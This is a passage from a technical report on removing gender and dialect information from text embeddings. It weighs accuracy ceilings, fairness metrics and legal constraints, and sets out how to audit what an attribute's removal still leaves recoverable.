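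The methods also struggled when the link was strong but not total. In a standard test with coloured digits, each digit has its own typical colour in training, and a lower colour variance means that colour predicts the digit more closely. Earlier studies reported results for variances from 0.02 to 0.05. Li and colleagues tested variances below 0.02, and every method's accuracy fell sharply until it was statistically indistinguishable from that of an untreated classifier. They warn that such strong links are more likely in small datasets.

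*SABAF* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, proposes filtering the attribute out of the input while preserving everything else, without using main-task labels. On the coloured digits, this method kept working at stronger levels of bias than the earlier methods.

### A ceiling on accuracy

A simpler limit on accuracy applies to yes-or-no tasks. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and a share p of the men and 1 − p of the women are surgeons, with p at least 0.5. Suppose too that predictions are independent of gender, so the system answers "surgeon" for the same share, q, of each group.

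1. Among men, the share of "surgeon" answers differs from the true share by |p − q|. Each error changes the count by one person, so the error rate for men is at least |p − q|.
2. By the same reasoning, the error rate for women is at least |q − (1 − p)|.
3. Whatever q is, these two distances add up to at least the distance between p and 1 − p, which is 2p − 1.
4. The groups are equally large, so the overall error rate is at least half of this, p − 0.5.

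Accuracy is therefore at most 1 − (p − 0.5) = 1.5 − p. The table compares this limit with the information bound for a vector that leaks nothing.

| Share of surgeons among men / women | Most information about profession, in bits | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 60% / 40% | 0.97 | 90% |
| 70% / 30% | 0.88 | 80% |
| 80% / 20% | 0.72 | 70% |
| 90% / 10% | 0.47 | 60% |
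| 100% / 0% | 0 | 50% |

Systems that reach the same accuracy ceiling can distribute their errors differently between groups. For example, if 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are surgeons and the rest are nurses, a system that answers "surgeon" for 50 people in each group would at best miss 30 male surgeons and misclassify 30 female nurses, which is 60 errors among 200 people. A system that answers "surgeon" for only 20 people in each group would also make 60 errors at best, but all of them would be missed male surgeons.

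*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a general lower bound on error. When predictions are independent of group, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the share of each group whose true label is positive), regardless of group size. If the groups' rates of positive predictions differ, the bound falls by that difference.

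This explains why SAL reached 83% in the earlier example, above the 70% ceiling. SAL equalised the groups' average scores, but the classifier still predicted "surgeon" for 63% of the men and 37% of the women. That 26-point difference lowers the minimum sum of the error rates from 60 points to 34, so accuracy can be as high as 83%.

Zhao and Gordon also tested adversarial training on census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes.

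| Strength of adversarial training | Overall error | Difference in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

Most of the improvement came with an accuracy loss of less than one point. Raising the strength from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and narrowed the difference by only 0.4, so a deployer who tried only the strongest setting would greatly overestimate the accuracy loss that removal requires.

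### Equal positive rates and equal true positive rates

The ceiling applies to a system that gives positive answers to both groups at the same rate. A zero TPR gap is a different requirement, because TPR is measured only on people who belong to the class. A perfect classifier has no TPR gap, since it recognises every surgeon of either gender, but in the 80/20 data it labels 80% of the men and 20% of the women as surgeons.

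Equalising the positive rates can create a gap in true positive rates. The system that labelled 50 people from each group as surgeons correctly identified all 20 female surgeons but only 50 of the 80 male ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points.

A deployer might want equality on both measures, along with equal false positive rates (the share of people outside the class whom the system wrongly places in it). Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that when the groups' true shares differ, features that meet all these conditions contain no information about the answer. For a single yes-or-no decision, the reason is visible in the formula for a group's positive rate:

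positive rate = (true share) × TPR + (1 − true share) × FPR.

If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), the rates at which the system predicts "surgeon" for them differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in their actual shares of surgeons. When those shares differ, the prediction rates can be equal only if TPR equals FPR, which means the system predicts "surgeon" as often for nurses as for surgeons.

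### Sentiment analysis with skewed training data

Shao and colleagues measured how much accuracy sentiment classifiers lost to bias removal as the link between dialect and sentiment in tweets grew stronger. They trained the classifiers on DeepMoji vectors and varied the skew in the training tweets from an even split (0.5) to 80/20 (0.8). They used SAL, the removal method, to delete two directions from the vectors.

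| Skew | Accuracy: no removal | Accuracy: INLP | Accuracy: SAL | TPR gap: no removal | TPR gap: INLP | TPR gap: SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

Up to 0.7, neither method reduced accuracy when rounded to two decimal places, and SAL left a much smaller gap. At 0.8, INLP almost eliminated the gap, but its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. SAL kept the original accuracy and more than halved the gap.

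INLP's training tweets were skewed, but its test set had equal numbers of each combination of dialect and sentiment. Half the test tweets in each dialect were therefore positive, so a perfect classifier would have had equal positive rates and the ceiling was 100%. The 70% ceiling for an 80/20 split doesn't explain INLP's loss, though the skew could still have lowered accuracy through training, as it did with Obliviator.

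Ravfogel and colleagues had run a similar experiment when they introduced INLP. At a skew of 0.8, INLP reduced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.67 and the gap from 0.45 to 0.15. Accuracy before removal rose with the skew, from 0.76 to 0.84, whereas in Shao and colleagues' experiment it fell. This suggests that Ravfogel and colleagues' test tweets were skewed too, so that classifiers gained accuracy by detecting dialect. If so, the 70% ceiling would apply to predictions independent of dialect, and much of the loss at 0.8 might have been unavoidable for a system meant to make such predictions. At 0.7, however, the ceiling would be 80%, and INLP reached only 66%.

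### Small gaps from useless classifiers

A classifier can have a small TPR gap because it does equally badly on both groups. For example, one that flips a coin recognises half the positive tweets in each dialect, so its gap is zero. Shao and colleagues raise this concern about INLP in their test with only 5,000 race labels, where its gaps were between 0.02 and 0.08 but its accuracy was only 0.57 to 0.59. They write that it is hard to tell whether INLP removed the bias accurately or corrupted the representations.

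Coin flips are also a useful comparison for less extreme cases. Suppose a deployer keeps a randomly chosen share m of the original classifier's answers and replaces the rest with coin flips. This shrinks the TPR gap to m times its original size and, if the two answers are equally common, shrinks the accuracy above 50% by the same factor. A removal method is worth using for fairness only if its gap is clearly smaller than the gap coin flips would give at the same accuracy.

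The table shows this test at a skew of 0.8. It includes an experiment from *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021), which used the same collection of tweets and a balanced test set.

| Experiment | Method | Accuracy | TPR gap | Gap from coin flips at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | No removal | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| | INLP | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
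| | SAL | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Han and colleagues | No removal | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| | INLP | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| | Adversarial training | 0.75 | 0.08 | None needed |

In both experiments, INLP did only slightly better than a coin flip. SAL did much better. Han and colleagues' adversarial training, which used several adversaries trained to detect race in different ways, both improved accuracy and narrowed the gap.

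The TPR gap can also be small even when other error rates differ. Han and colleagues tested DeepMoji's own emoji predictions, merged into happy and sad, and found an accuracy of 61.4%. The TPR gap was only 0.5 points, but the true negative rate, the share of negative tweets recognised as negative, differed by 18 points between the dialects.

### Avoidable and unavoidable loss

Whether removing bias must reduce accuracy depends on the goal and the population. If a recruiter requires the system to label equal shares of men and women as surgeons, but 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons, no method can exceed 70% accuracy. That limit doesn't apply if the recruiter wants only a small gap in true positive rates. The relevant percentages of surgeons are those among the people the system will serve, which may differ from those in the training data.

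In Shao and colleagues' experiment at a skew of 0.8, INLP lost 20 points of accuracy. That loss was avoidable, since SAL kept the original accuracy on the same test, though with a larger gap. INLP lost only about three points in Han and colleagues' version, which is further evidence that the larger loss was avoidable. The settings may explain part of the difference. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the number of INLP rounds controls the balance between accuracy and the gap, so a deployer who sees accuracy collapse should try fewer rounds before concluding that the data is the cause.

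Other methods also fall short of the best possible combination of usefulness and fairness. Smola and Smola tested three kinds of encoder designed to produce fair features, using census and criminal justice data. They measured usefulness as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and unfairness as the sum of violations of the different fairness conditions. Most of the encoders were well below the best possible combination. A much simpler method, which chose randomised decision thresholds for each group, came close to it. This method requires each person's group at the time of the decision, so it may not suit a deployer who cannot collect or use that information.

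Protecting privacy can require a larger loss of accuracy than improving fairness on the same data. Han and colleagues' adversarial training improved sentiment accuracy and cut the TPR gap by about three-quarters, but a linear classifier could still predict race from the vectors with 84.5% accuracy, down from 85.6%. INLP reduced this to 66.6%, but lost some sentiment accuracy and left a larger TPR gap. A recruiter who keeps the vectors in-house might reasonably choose the first method, but neither would protect a hospital that shares its vectors.

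## Setting the acceptable loss

When the attribute helps predict the right answer, removing it can lower accuracy, so the deployer has to decide how large a drop to accept. Shao and colleagues ask practitioners to consider their "tolerance level" for such a drop but suggest no figure. No single figure would fit every system, since a two-point drop might mean a few irrelevant job adverts in one and missed diagnoses in another.

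### Choosing the limits

A recruiting firm that predicts people's professions from their biographies and sends them matching vacancies could set its limits in six steps.

1. Name the harm of an error and who bears it. If the system takes a nurse for a teacher, she doesn't see nursing vacancies. The firm loses at most a commission, so its own losses are a poor guide to the limit.
2. Choose a performance measure that reflects this harm. Overall accuracy counts every biography equally, so professors make up 30% of the score on Bias in Bios and rappers 0.4%. A system that never recognised a rapper would lose less than half a point. If the firm wants to serve every profession, it should also average the true positive rate across professions.
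3. Set a ceiling on the loss, both overall and for each group. Men make up 53.7% of the biographies, so a two-point overall loss could mean a loss of more than four points for women and none for men.
4. Set the bias reduction required. The usual TPR gap is an average across professions, and with 28 professions an average of 0.07 is compatible with a 37-point gap in one of them. The firm therefore needs a limit on the largest gap as well.
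5. Write the limits down before anyone sees results, and name the person who may change them. Developers can then tune the methods on one set of biographies and check the limits once on another.
6. Apply the same limits to simpler remedies, such as rebalancing the training data or adjusting decision thresholds.

Checking a limit for a small group takes more data than many deployers have. If a classifier recognises about 70% of the people in a group, testing it on 100 of them gives a 95% margin of error of nine points, and reducing that to three points takes about 900 people. Bias in Bios contains only 1,406 rappers, so a test set with a quarter of the data would have about 350, including both men and women. Comparing two methods on the same people usually narrows the margin, but the firm may still have to pool related professions or collect more biographies. If a group has too few people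 to tell whether it meets the limit, the firm shouldn't count it as passing.

### Applying them to the profession results

Shao and colleagues compared SAL with INLP on about 115,000 biographies, a quarter of which they kept for testing. They encoded the biographies with BERT and with FastText, an older encoder that builds a text's vector from the vectors of its words.

| Encoder | Method | Accuracy | TPR gap | Extra errors per 10,000 biographies |
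|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No removal | 0.80 | 0.21 | – |
| BERT | INLP | 0.69 | 0.06 | about 1,100 |
| BERT | SAL, one direction | 0.78 | 0.17 | about 200 |
| BERT | SAL, two directions | 0.78 | 0.09 | about 200 |
| FastText | No removal | 0.75 | 0.20 | – |
| FastText | INLP | 0.71 | 0.09 | 400 to 500 |
| FastText | SAL, one direction | 0.76 | 0.18 | about 100 fewer |
| FastText | SAL, two directions | 0.76 | 0.12 | about 100 fewer |

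The error counts are net figures, so SAL's 200 extra errors with BERT could mean that 500 people newly get a wrong answer and 300 newly get a right one. The firm should count both groups.

Suppose the firm uses BERT, accepts a loss of at most three points and wants to cut the gap by two-thirds, to 0.07.

| Limit | INLP | SAL, two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy loss of at most 3 points | Fails, with a loss of 11 | Passes, with a loss of 2 |
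| TPR gap of at most 0.07 | Passes, at 0.06 | Fails, at 0.09 |
| Both | Fails | Fails |

SAL meets only the loss limit and INLP meets only the gap limit, so neither method passes both. Someone who saw the results before setting the limits could choose them to justify either method. For example, raising the gap limit to 0.10 would let SAL pass. The original classifier also meets the loss limit, because it loses no accuracy, so a loss limit without a gap limit gives no reason to remove bias.

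The number of errors added per point also rises as the gap narrows. Moving from the original classifier to SAL narrows the gap by 12 points and adds 200 errors per 10,000 biographies, or about 17 errors per point. Moving from SAL to INLP narrows it by three more points and adds 900 errors, or about 300 per point. But removing more doesn't always reduce accuracy further. Dropping SAL's second direction narrowed the gap from 0.17 to 0.09 with no further measured loss.

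Both methods do much better than random answers. If the firm replaced enough of the original classifier's answers with random professions to lower accuracy to 0.69, the gap would still be about 0.18.

If a firm's limits rule out both methods, it can run fewer rounds of INLP, or try another removal method or encoder. Sending some biographies through INLP and the rest through SAL is less promising, because guaranteeing a gap of 0.07 would mean sending two-thirds through INLP, which would lower accuracy to 0.72. If nothing passes, the firm can keep people in charge of the matching, or change a limit and record why. A good reason would be new evidence about the harm of an error, such as a finding that most people correct a wrong profession themselves.

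### Rebalancing data and adjusting thresholds

Rebalancing leaves the representation alone and changes how much each training example counts. To break the link between gender g and profession y, a developer can give each example the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) · P(y) / P(g, y).

In the earlier example, where the two groups are equally large and 80% of the men but 20% of the women are surgeons, each male surgeon gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625 and each female surgeon a weight of 2.5. In the weighted data, half of each gender are surgeons, so gender no longer helps a classifier predict profession. The developer needs gender labels for training but not for later decisions. However, a few heavily weighted people can strongly influence the result.

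Adjusting thresholds changes only the final decision. If a classifier recognises a smaller share of female surgeons than of male ones, the deployer can lower the score a woman needs to be classified as a surgeon until the rates match. The system then recognises more female surgeons but also mistakes more women in other professions for surgeons.

But this remedy may be illegal in hiring. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law on employment discrimination, forbids employers to use different cutoff scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. A US recruiter would therefore have to start with rebalancing. If rebalancing meets every limit, the firm doesn't need a projection to make its decisions fairer. Neither remedy hides gender in the vectors, so a hospital that shares its vectors would still need to remove it.

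### Levelling down

A gap between groups can close because the system gets worse for the group it served better, which is called levelling down. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a gender gap among surgeons with their simplest classifier. The table shows three ways to close that gap, for 1,000 surgeons of each gender.

| Outcome | Men recognised | Women recognised | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 710 | 545 | 16.5 points |
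| Women gain | 710 | 710 | 0 |
| Men lose | 545 | 545 | 0 |
| Both lose | 400 | 400 | 0 |

Measured by the gap alone, the last three outcomes are equally good, although women are better off in only one of them.

The profession results don't show which of these happened. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy for men and for women, so when INLP lowered it by 11 points with BERT, at least one gender must have lost 11 points or more. Shao and colleagues report overall accuracy and the gap but not the separate rates for men and women, so the gap may have narrowed in some professions without any improvement for women.

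Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods make every group worse off or bring the better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. They attribute this to researchers measuring fairness only by how performance is distributed between groups, so their corrections can only change that distribution. They call the result "strict egalitarianism by default" and say it conflicts with the field's presumed aim of improving outcomes for disadvantaged groups. They don't rule out such levelling down, but find that researchers fail to do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it. They propose a framework based on harms instead.

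A loss for one group can be a gain for another. If a firm has 100 interviews to offer, every place that a man loses goes to someone else. Some of the lost accuracy may also have come from a stereotype. If the original classifier recognised a male surgeon partly because he was a man, he had no strong claim to that advantage. An older philosophical debate concerns losses that benefit nobody. Derek Parfit named the "levelling-down objection" to the view that equality is valuable in itself, and Larry Temkin answered that inequality can be bad even when removing it benefits nobody.

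The first reply is convincing for jobs but fails for medical diagnosis, where missing one patient's illness doesn't help another patient. The second explains why the better-served group might lose some accuracy, but doesn't justify a method that leaves the worse-served group no better off. Temkin's reply is coherent, but a recruiter would struggle to explain to female surgeons why the gap had closed without any more of them being recognised. The firm can guard against this by also requiring that the worse-served group's true positive rate rise and that no group's rate fall by more than a stated amount.

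### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act leaves the acceptable level of accuracy largely to the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions for use must declare that level and how the provider measured it. *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the acknowledged state of the art. A provider with written limits on accuracy loss would already have much of the reasoning it needs to defend the level it declares.

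The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A provider therefore can't use high accuracy to excuse ignoring these biases, but the Act doesn't specify how many points of accuracy a given reduction in bias is worth.

Measuring bias by group requires data about the groups. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets more organisations, including those that deploy high-risk systems, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. Racial origin and health count as sensitive data under EU law, but gender doesn't, so ordinary data protection rules cover gender labels.

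These high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to the same regulation, delays to technical standards and national oversight had made compliance harder than expected. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

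EU equality law already applies to hiring, though. It prohibits practices that put one sex or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. An employer would find it hard to argue that a classifier was necessary if an equally accurate one with less disparity was available.

### The less discriminatory alternative in US law

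US law puts a similar comparison at the end of a three-step test for disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice falls more heavily on one protected group. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, sets out the steps:

1. The person who complains shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
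2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person who complains can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice with less disparate impact.

How much accuracy an employer must give up depends on how courts read the third step. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the alternative must be equally effective, taking account of its cost, and that the employer should win if equal effectiveness is reasonably debatable. The statute doesn't use the words "equally effective". It defines an alternative practice by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*, one of the cases the Office cites for its reading. This leaves the strict reading open to challenge, though the date doesn't settle the matter because *Wards Cove* quotes a 1988 opinion.

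Suppose applicants challenge the BERT profession classifier and propose SAL as the alternative. SAL more than halves the TPR gap but adds 200 errors per 10,000 biographies, so under the Office's reading the employer could reject it as less effective. With FastText, SAL narrowed the gap from 0.20 to 0.12 and slightly improved accuracy. An employer could then object only to the cost of the change, which is small because the projection takes less than a second to compute.

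The applicants would need more evidence than the TPR gap, because disparate-impact cases usually compare the share of each group that an employer selects. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If a tool shortlists 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 0.75, which is below four-fifths even if the tool shortlists qualified men and qualified women at the same rate.

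An employer who acts to reduce a disparity also takes a legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for keeping the results. The Court accepted that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they use it. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even neutral measures as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Courts have not settled how this applies to bias removal. A firm that sets its limits and chooses its method before scoring real applicants is probably safer than one that changes the method after seeing whom it selected.

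The June opinion states the federal government's position, but it doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Burrows (2026), the EEOC's former chair, disagrees with this direction and calls existing civil rights law one of the few tools for holding automated hiring to account in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*.

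Federal protection has also narrowed in lending. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed its credit rules to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a lawsuit seeking to overturn it.

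State law varies, so a firm that operates in several states can't rely on the federal position alone when it sets its limits. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules for lenders. By contrast, Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that Colorado repealed an AI law before it took effect, including its duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The replacement applies from 1 January 2027.

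### When removal costs little or nothing

In several experiments, removing bias did not reduce accuracy. With FastText, SAL slightly improved accuracy in predicting professions. On the sentiment task, SAL left accuracy unchanged, and the adversarial training of Han and colleagues raised it.

Both sentiment experiments used balanced test sets, where relying on dialect does not improve a classifier's accuracy. On test data as skewed as the training data, removing dialect information in the same way could appear to lower accuracy, so the deployer needs a test set that matches the people the system will serve.

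The FastText result is harder to explain in this way, because gender and profession are linked in the biographies. BERT lost two points on the same task, so whether accuracy falls at all can depend on the encoder. A deployer should therefore treat the tolerance as a maximum. If one method meets the gap limit with no loss, there is no reason to accept another that loses three points, even if the tolerance allows it.

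### The cost of delay

Setting limits and testing against them takes time, and a biased system may keep running in the meantime. If SAL narrowed a 21-point gap in one profession to nine points entirely by recognising more women, the old system would miss 120 more of every 1,000 women in that profession than the system with SAL would.

Whether to wait depends on how long the test takes and what could go wrong without it. Let A be the number of people whom removal would spare from harm each week if it works, and B the number it would harm each week if it fails. Let p be the chance that it fails, L the number of weeks before anyone would notice, and T the number of weeks that testing takes. If testing would reveal a failure and the harms are equally serious, testing first is better when

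p · B · L > (1 − p) · A · T.

Suppose A and B are both 100, the chance of failure is 10%, and a failure would go unnoticed for 26 weeks. The left side is then 260 people and the right side is 90 people per week of testing, so a two-week test is justified but a two-month test isn't.

Even a simple method can widen the gap it is meant to reduce without lowering accuracy. When Shao and colleagues gave SAL only 5,000 race labels and removed one direction, the average true positive rate gap on evenly split tweets rose from 0.14 to 0.41, while sentiment accuracy stayed at 0.76. When they removed one direction using the full set of labels, the gap stayed at 0.14.

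The deployer can also reduce the harm of waiting by no longer using the system for the decisions where the gap is largest, or by having people review them, although reviewers have their own biases. It can run the cleaned classifier alongside the old one without acting on the cleaned one's answers, then use it for a small share of decisions while keeping the old version ready.

Delay is a weaker objection when the purpose is privacy. A hospital that hasn't yet shared its vectors doesn't harm patients' privacy by waiting, and once it shares them, it can't take them back if the removal turns out to have failed. If it already shares unprotected vectors, it should stop while it tests.

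## Testing what still leaks

A limit on leakage is useful only if the deployer can measure leakage reliably. A hospital that trains one quick probe and tests it on 500 patients can easily miss a leak that its software supplier would find. A good audit trains its probes using at least the data, models and effort that the expected adversary would have.

### The audit in order

1. Before fitting the removal, set aside labelled texts that it will never use. Divide them into one part for training probes, one for tuning them and one for the final test. Keep all texts by one person in the same part, or a probe may score well by recognising the writer.
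2. Fit the removal method and freeze it.
3. Train several probes on the cleaned vectors, covering every kind of model the adversary could use.
4. Tune each probe, and run it on the original vectors to confirm that it can find the attribute there.
5. Report the accuracy of the strongest probe next to the majority rate, the share of people in the commonest group. State how many probes competed and how many texts the test used.
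6. Run a statistical test of whether the cleaned vectors and the attribute are independent.
7. Retrain the main-task classifier on the cleaned vectors, then test its answers too.

Step 1 matters because removal often works less well on new texts. A deployer who shares the vectors used to fit the removal should also test those, since the recipient will have them.

### Choosing and tuning the probes

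The tests of the two nonlinear removal methods of 2026 are useful examples for steps 3 to 5. Akbari and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers from three random starts and support vector machines with seven settings, from smooth boundaries to very irregular ones. They reported the best of the ten results. Simai and colleagues used a larger network with five hidden layers and took the best of three starts. As a further check, they tried a smaller network, seven support vector machines and two nearest-neighbour classifiers.

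Much earlier work probed for leakage using a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, taken from a standard software library. Simai and colleagues warn that such a weak probe underestimates leakage and makes bias removal look more effective than it is.

Even a strong probe can fail because it is hard to train. The neural networks in Akbari and colleagues' study failed until the researchers compressed the vectors. An audit should therefore try the probes on both the original and the compressed vectors, and train them on increasing amounts of data. If accuracy is still rising at the largest amount, an adversary with more labeled data would probably do better.

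Akbari and colleagues also measured accuracy on the probe's training biographies. As removal progressed, a network with five hidden layers could barely fit even these, which suggests that the vectors of men and women overlapped. The researchers caution that a flexible enough probe can memorise any finite sample, so this check needs a probe of reasonable size. They don't accept two-dimensional plots of the vectors as evidence, because such plots often distort distances.

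### How many texts the test needs

Suppose 54% of the people in a test set are men. A probe that always answers "man" is right 54% of the time, so a score of 56% might indicate a leak or might be luck. The standard error gives the typical size of the luck:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the majority rate and n is the number of test texts. With 5,000 texts, it is √(0.54 × 0.46/5,000), or 0.7 points.

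| Test texts | Standard error | A score of 56%, in standard errors above 54% | Highest true accuracy consistent with a score of 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.9 | 57.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.3 | 56.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 2.8 | 55.2% |
| 20,000 | 0.4 points | 5.7 | 54.6% |

By chance alone, a score will be more than 1.6 standard errors above the majority rate about 5% of the time. A score of 56% on 5,000 texts is therefore good evidence of a leak, but the same score on 500 texts is almost no evidence. The last column uses the same 5% level. A hospital whose probe scores 54% on 500 patients can't rule out a real accuracy above 57%.

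These figures are for samples in which each text comes from a different person. Ten tweets by one author share that author's race and style, so they provide much less evidence than ten tweets by ten authors.

Using the majority rate as the baseline can also hide a leak. A probe that has no information and answers "man" and "woman" equally often will be right 50% of the time. If a probe that splits its answers evenly scores 53%, that would suggest a leak, even though the score is below the 54% majority rate. Testing on equal numbers of men and women avoids this problem, because any uninformed probe then averages 50%.

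### Correcting for the best of several probes

The strongest probe is the right one to report for privacy, since an adversary would also keep whichever model worked best. But picking the highest of ten scores also picks the luckiest. Suppose ten probes know nothing, each has an expected accuracy of 54%, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one passes the 5% threshold is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

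On average, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 standard errors too high. That is 1.1 points with 5,000 texts and 3.4 points with 500.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of probes. With ten probes, each has to pass a 0.5% threshold, which is 2.6 standard errors. On 5,000 texts, a probe then has to score at least 55.8%, so a best score of 56% still counts as evidence of a leak. On 500 texts, it has to score at least 59.7%. The correction is somewhat too strict, because probes trained on the same vectors tend to make similar errors.

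A deployer can avoid the correction by choosing the best probe on the tuning data and running only that one on the final test. The deployer can also keep all ten sets of answers, shuffle the attribute labels of the test texts many times, and record the best of the ten scores after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a best score as high as the one from the real labels, luck is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling accounts for the similarity between probes and requires no retraining.

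The table gives the number of test texts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a leak, calculated the same way and again with a majority rate of 54%.

| Probe's true accuracy | One probe | Best of ten, with the simple correction |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 610 | 1,200 |
| 56% | 3,800 | 7,300 |
| 55% | 15,400 | 29,000 |

A similar problem arises from choosing between versions of the removal itself, as Simai and colleagues did when they reported the best of five training runs. A deployer who does this should test the chosen version on texts that weren't used to choose it.

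### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

An attribute can be fully recoverable from a vector even if every probe in the audit fails to detect it. Suppose a vector has ten yes-or-no coordinates, each set by a separate coin flip, and the person is a woman exactly when the number of yeses is even. Any nine of the coordinates give no information about gender, but someone who knows the rule can determine it every time from all ten. A probe would have to learn the rule or see examples of most of the 1,024 combinations.

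Ordinary encoders are unlikely to hide gender so neatly, but a removal method that trains against smooth classifiers might produce a similar result. Akbari and colleagues point out that removal is a fixed function, so if it only shuffles the two groups' vectors among one another, someone may be able to undo the shuffling. The information is gone only when the two groups' distributions match.

The audit's conclusion should therefore describe what the deployer tried and found, such as "The best of ten probes, trained on 20,000 biographies, scored 55% against a majority rate of 54%." It would be a guess to conclude from this result that the vectors contain no information about gender.

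### Testing independence directly

For step 6, a deployer can use the permutation test that Simai and colleagues ran. It compares HSIC for the real attribute labels with HSIC after the labels are randomly shuffled. The test needs no probe and can detect dependence that probes barely detect. On the sentiment tweets, none of their extra probes scored more than one point above the majority rate, but four of the 20 permutation tests with 2,000 tweets found dependence in the cleaned vectors. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

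A deployer should run the test with at least as many texts as the adversary could label. A failed test shows that some dependence remains, but not whether anyone could use it to identify a person's race. A passed test doesn't rule out dependence, because HSIC with a badly chosen kernel can need a very large sample to detect some patterns.

The ordinary version of the test covers the whole dataset, so it can miss a leak among people in the same profession. The deployer can look for one by shuffling gender labels only within each profession.

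### Testing the decisions

The retrained classifier should be tested separately, because leakage from the vectors poorly predicts how the classifier treats each group. Akbari and colleagues measured both at several stages of removal. The table shows their results for tweets in which African-American English made up 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones.

| Race accuracy of the probe | Sentiment accuracy | Difference in positive predictions | TPR gap |
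|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 72.4% | 37.5 points | 0.38 |
| 75% | 70.4% | 22.9 points | 0.24 |
| 65% | 64.1% | 2.0 points | 0.09 |
| 55% | 57.8% | 6.7 points | 0.09 |

Moving from 65% to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy by another six points without narrowing the TPR gap. A deployer who wanted only fairer decisions could have stopped earlier, but a probe on the vectors wouldn't have shown this.

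Auditors should also train a probe to predict the attribute from the classifier's answers, because a classifier with many possible answers can reveal an attribute that linear probes can't find in the vectors. If other people will see the scores behind the answers, the probe should receive those too.

Random error also affects the TPR gap. The usual summary squares the gap for each profession, so random errors add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose a classifier recognises 70% of the men and 70% of the women in every profession, and the test set has 100 of each. The standard error of each gap is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 0.065. This perfectly fair classifier would show a summary gap of about the same size, close to some of the best published results. Shuffling the gender labels within each profession and recomputing the summary shows how much of a reported gap is noise.

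### Removal with few labels

Removing an attribute and testing for what still leaks both require data from people whose attribute is known. Shao and colleagues ran an experiment with race labels for only 5,000 of 100,000 tweets, and repeated it ten times with different random subsets. The table compares INLP with SAL in that experiment.

| African-American English among positive tweets | Accuracy: no removal | Accuracy: INLP | Accuracy: SAL, two directions | TPR gap: no removal | TPR gap: INLP | TPR gap: SAL, two directions |
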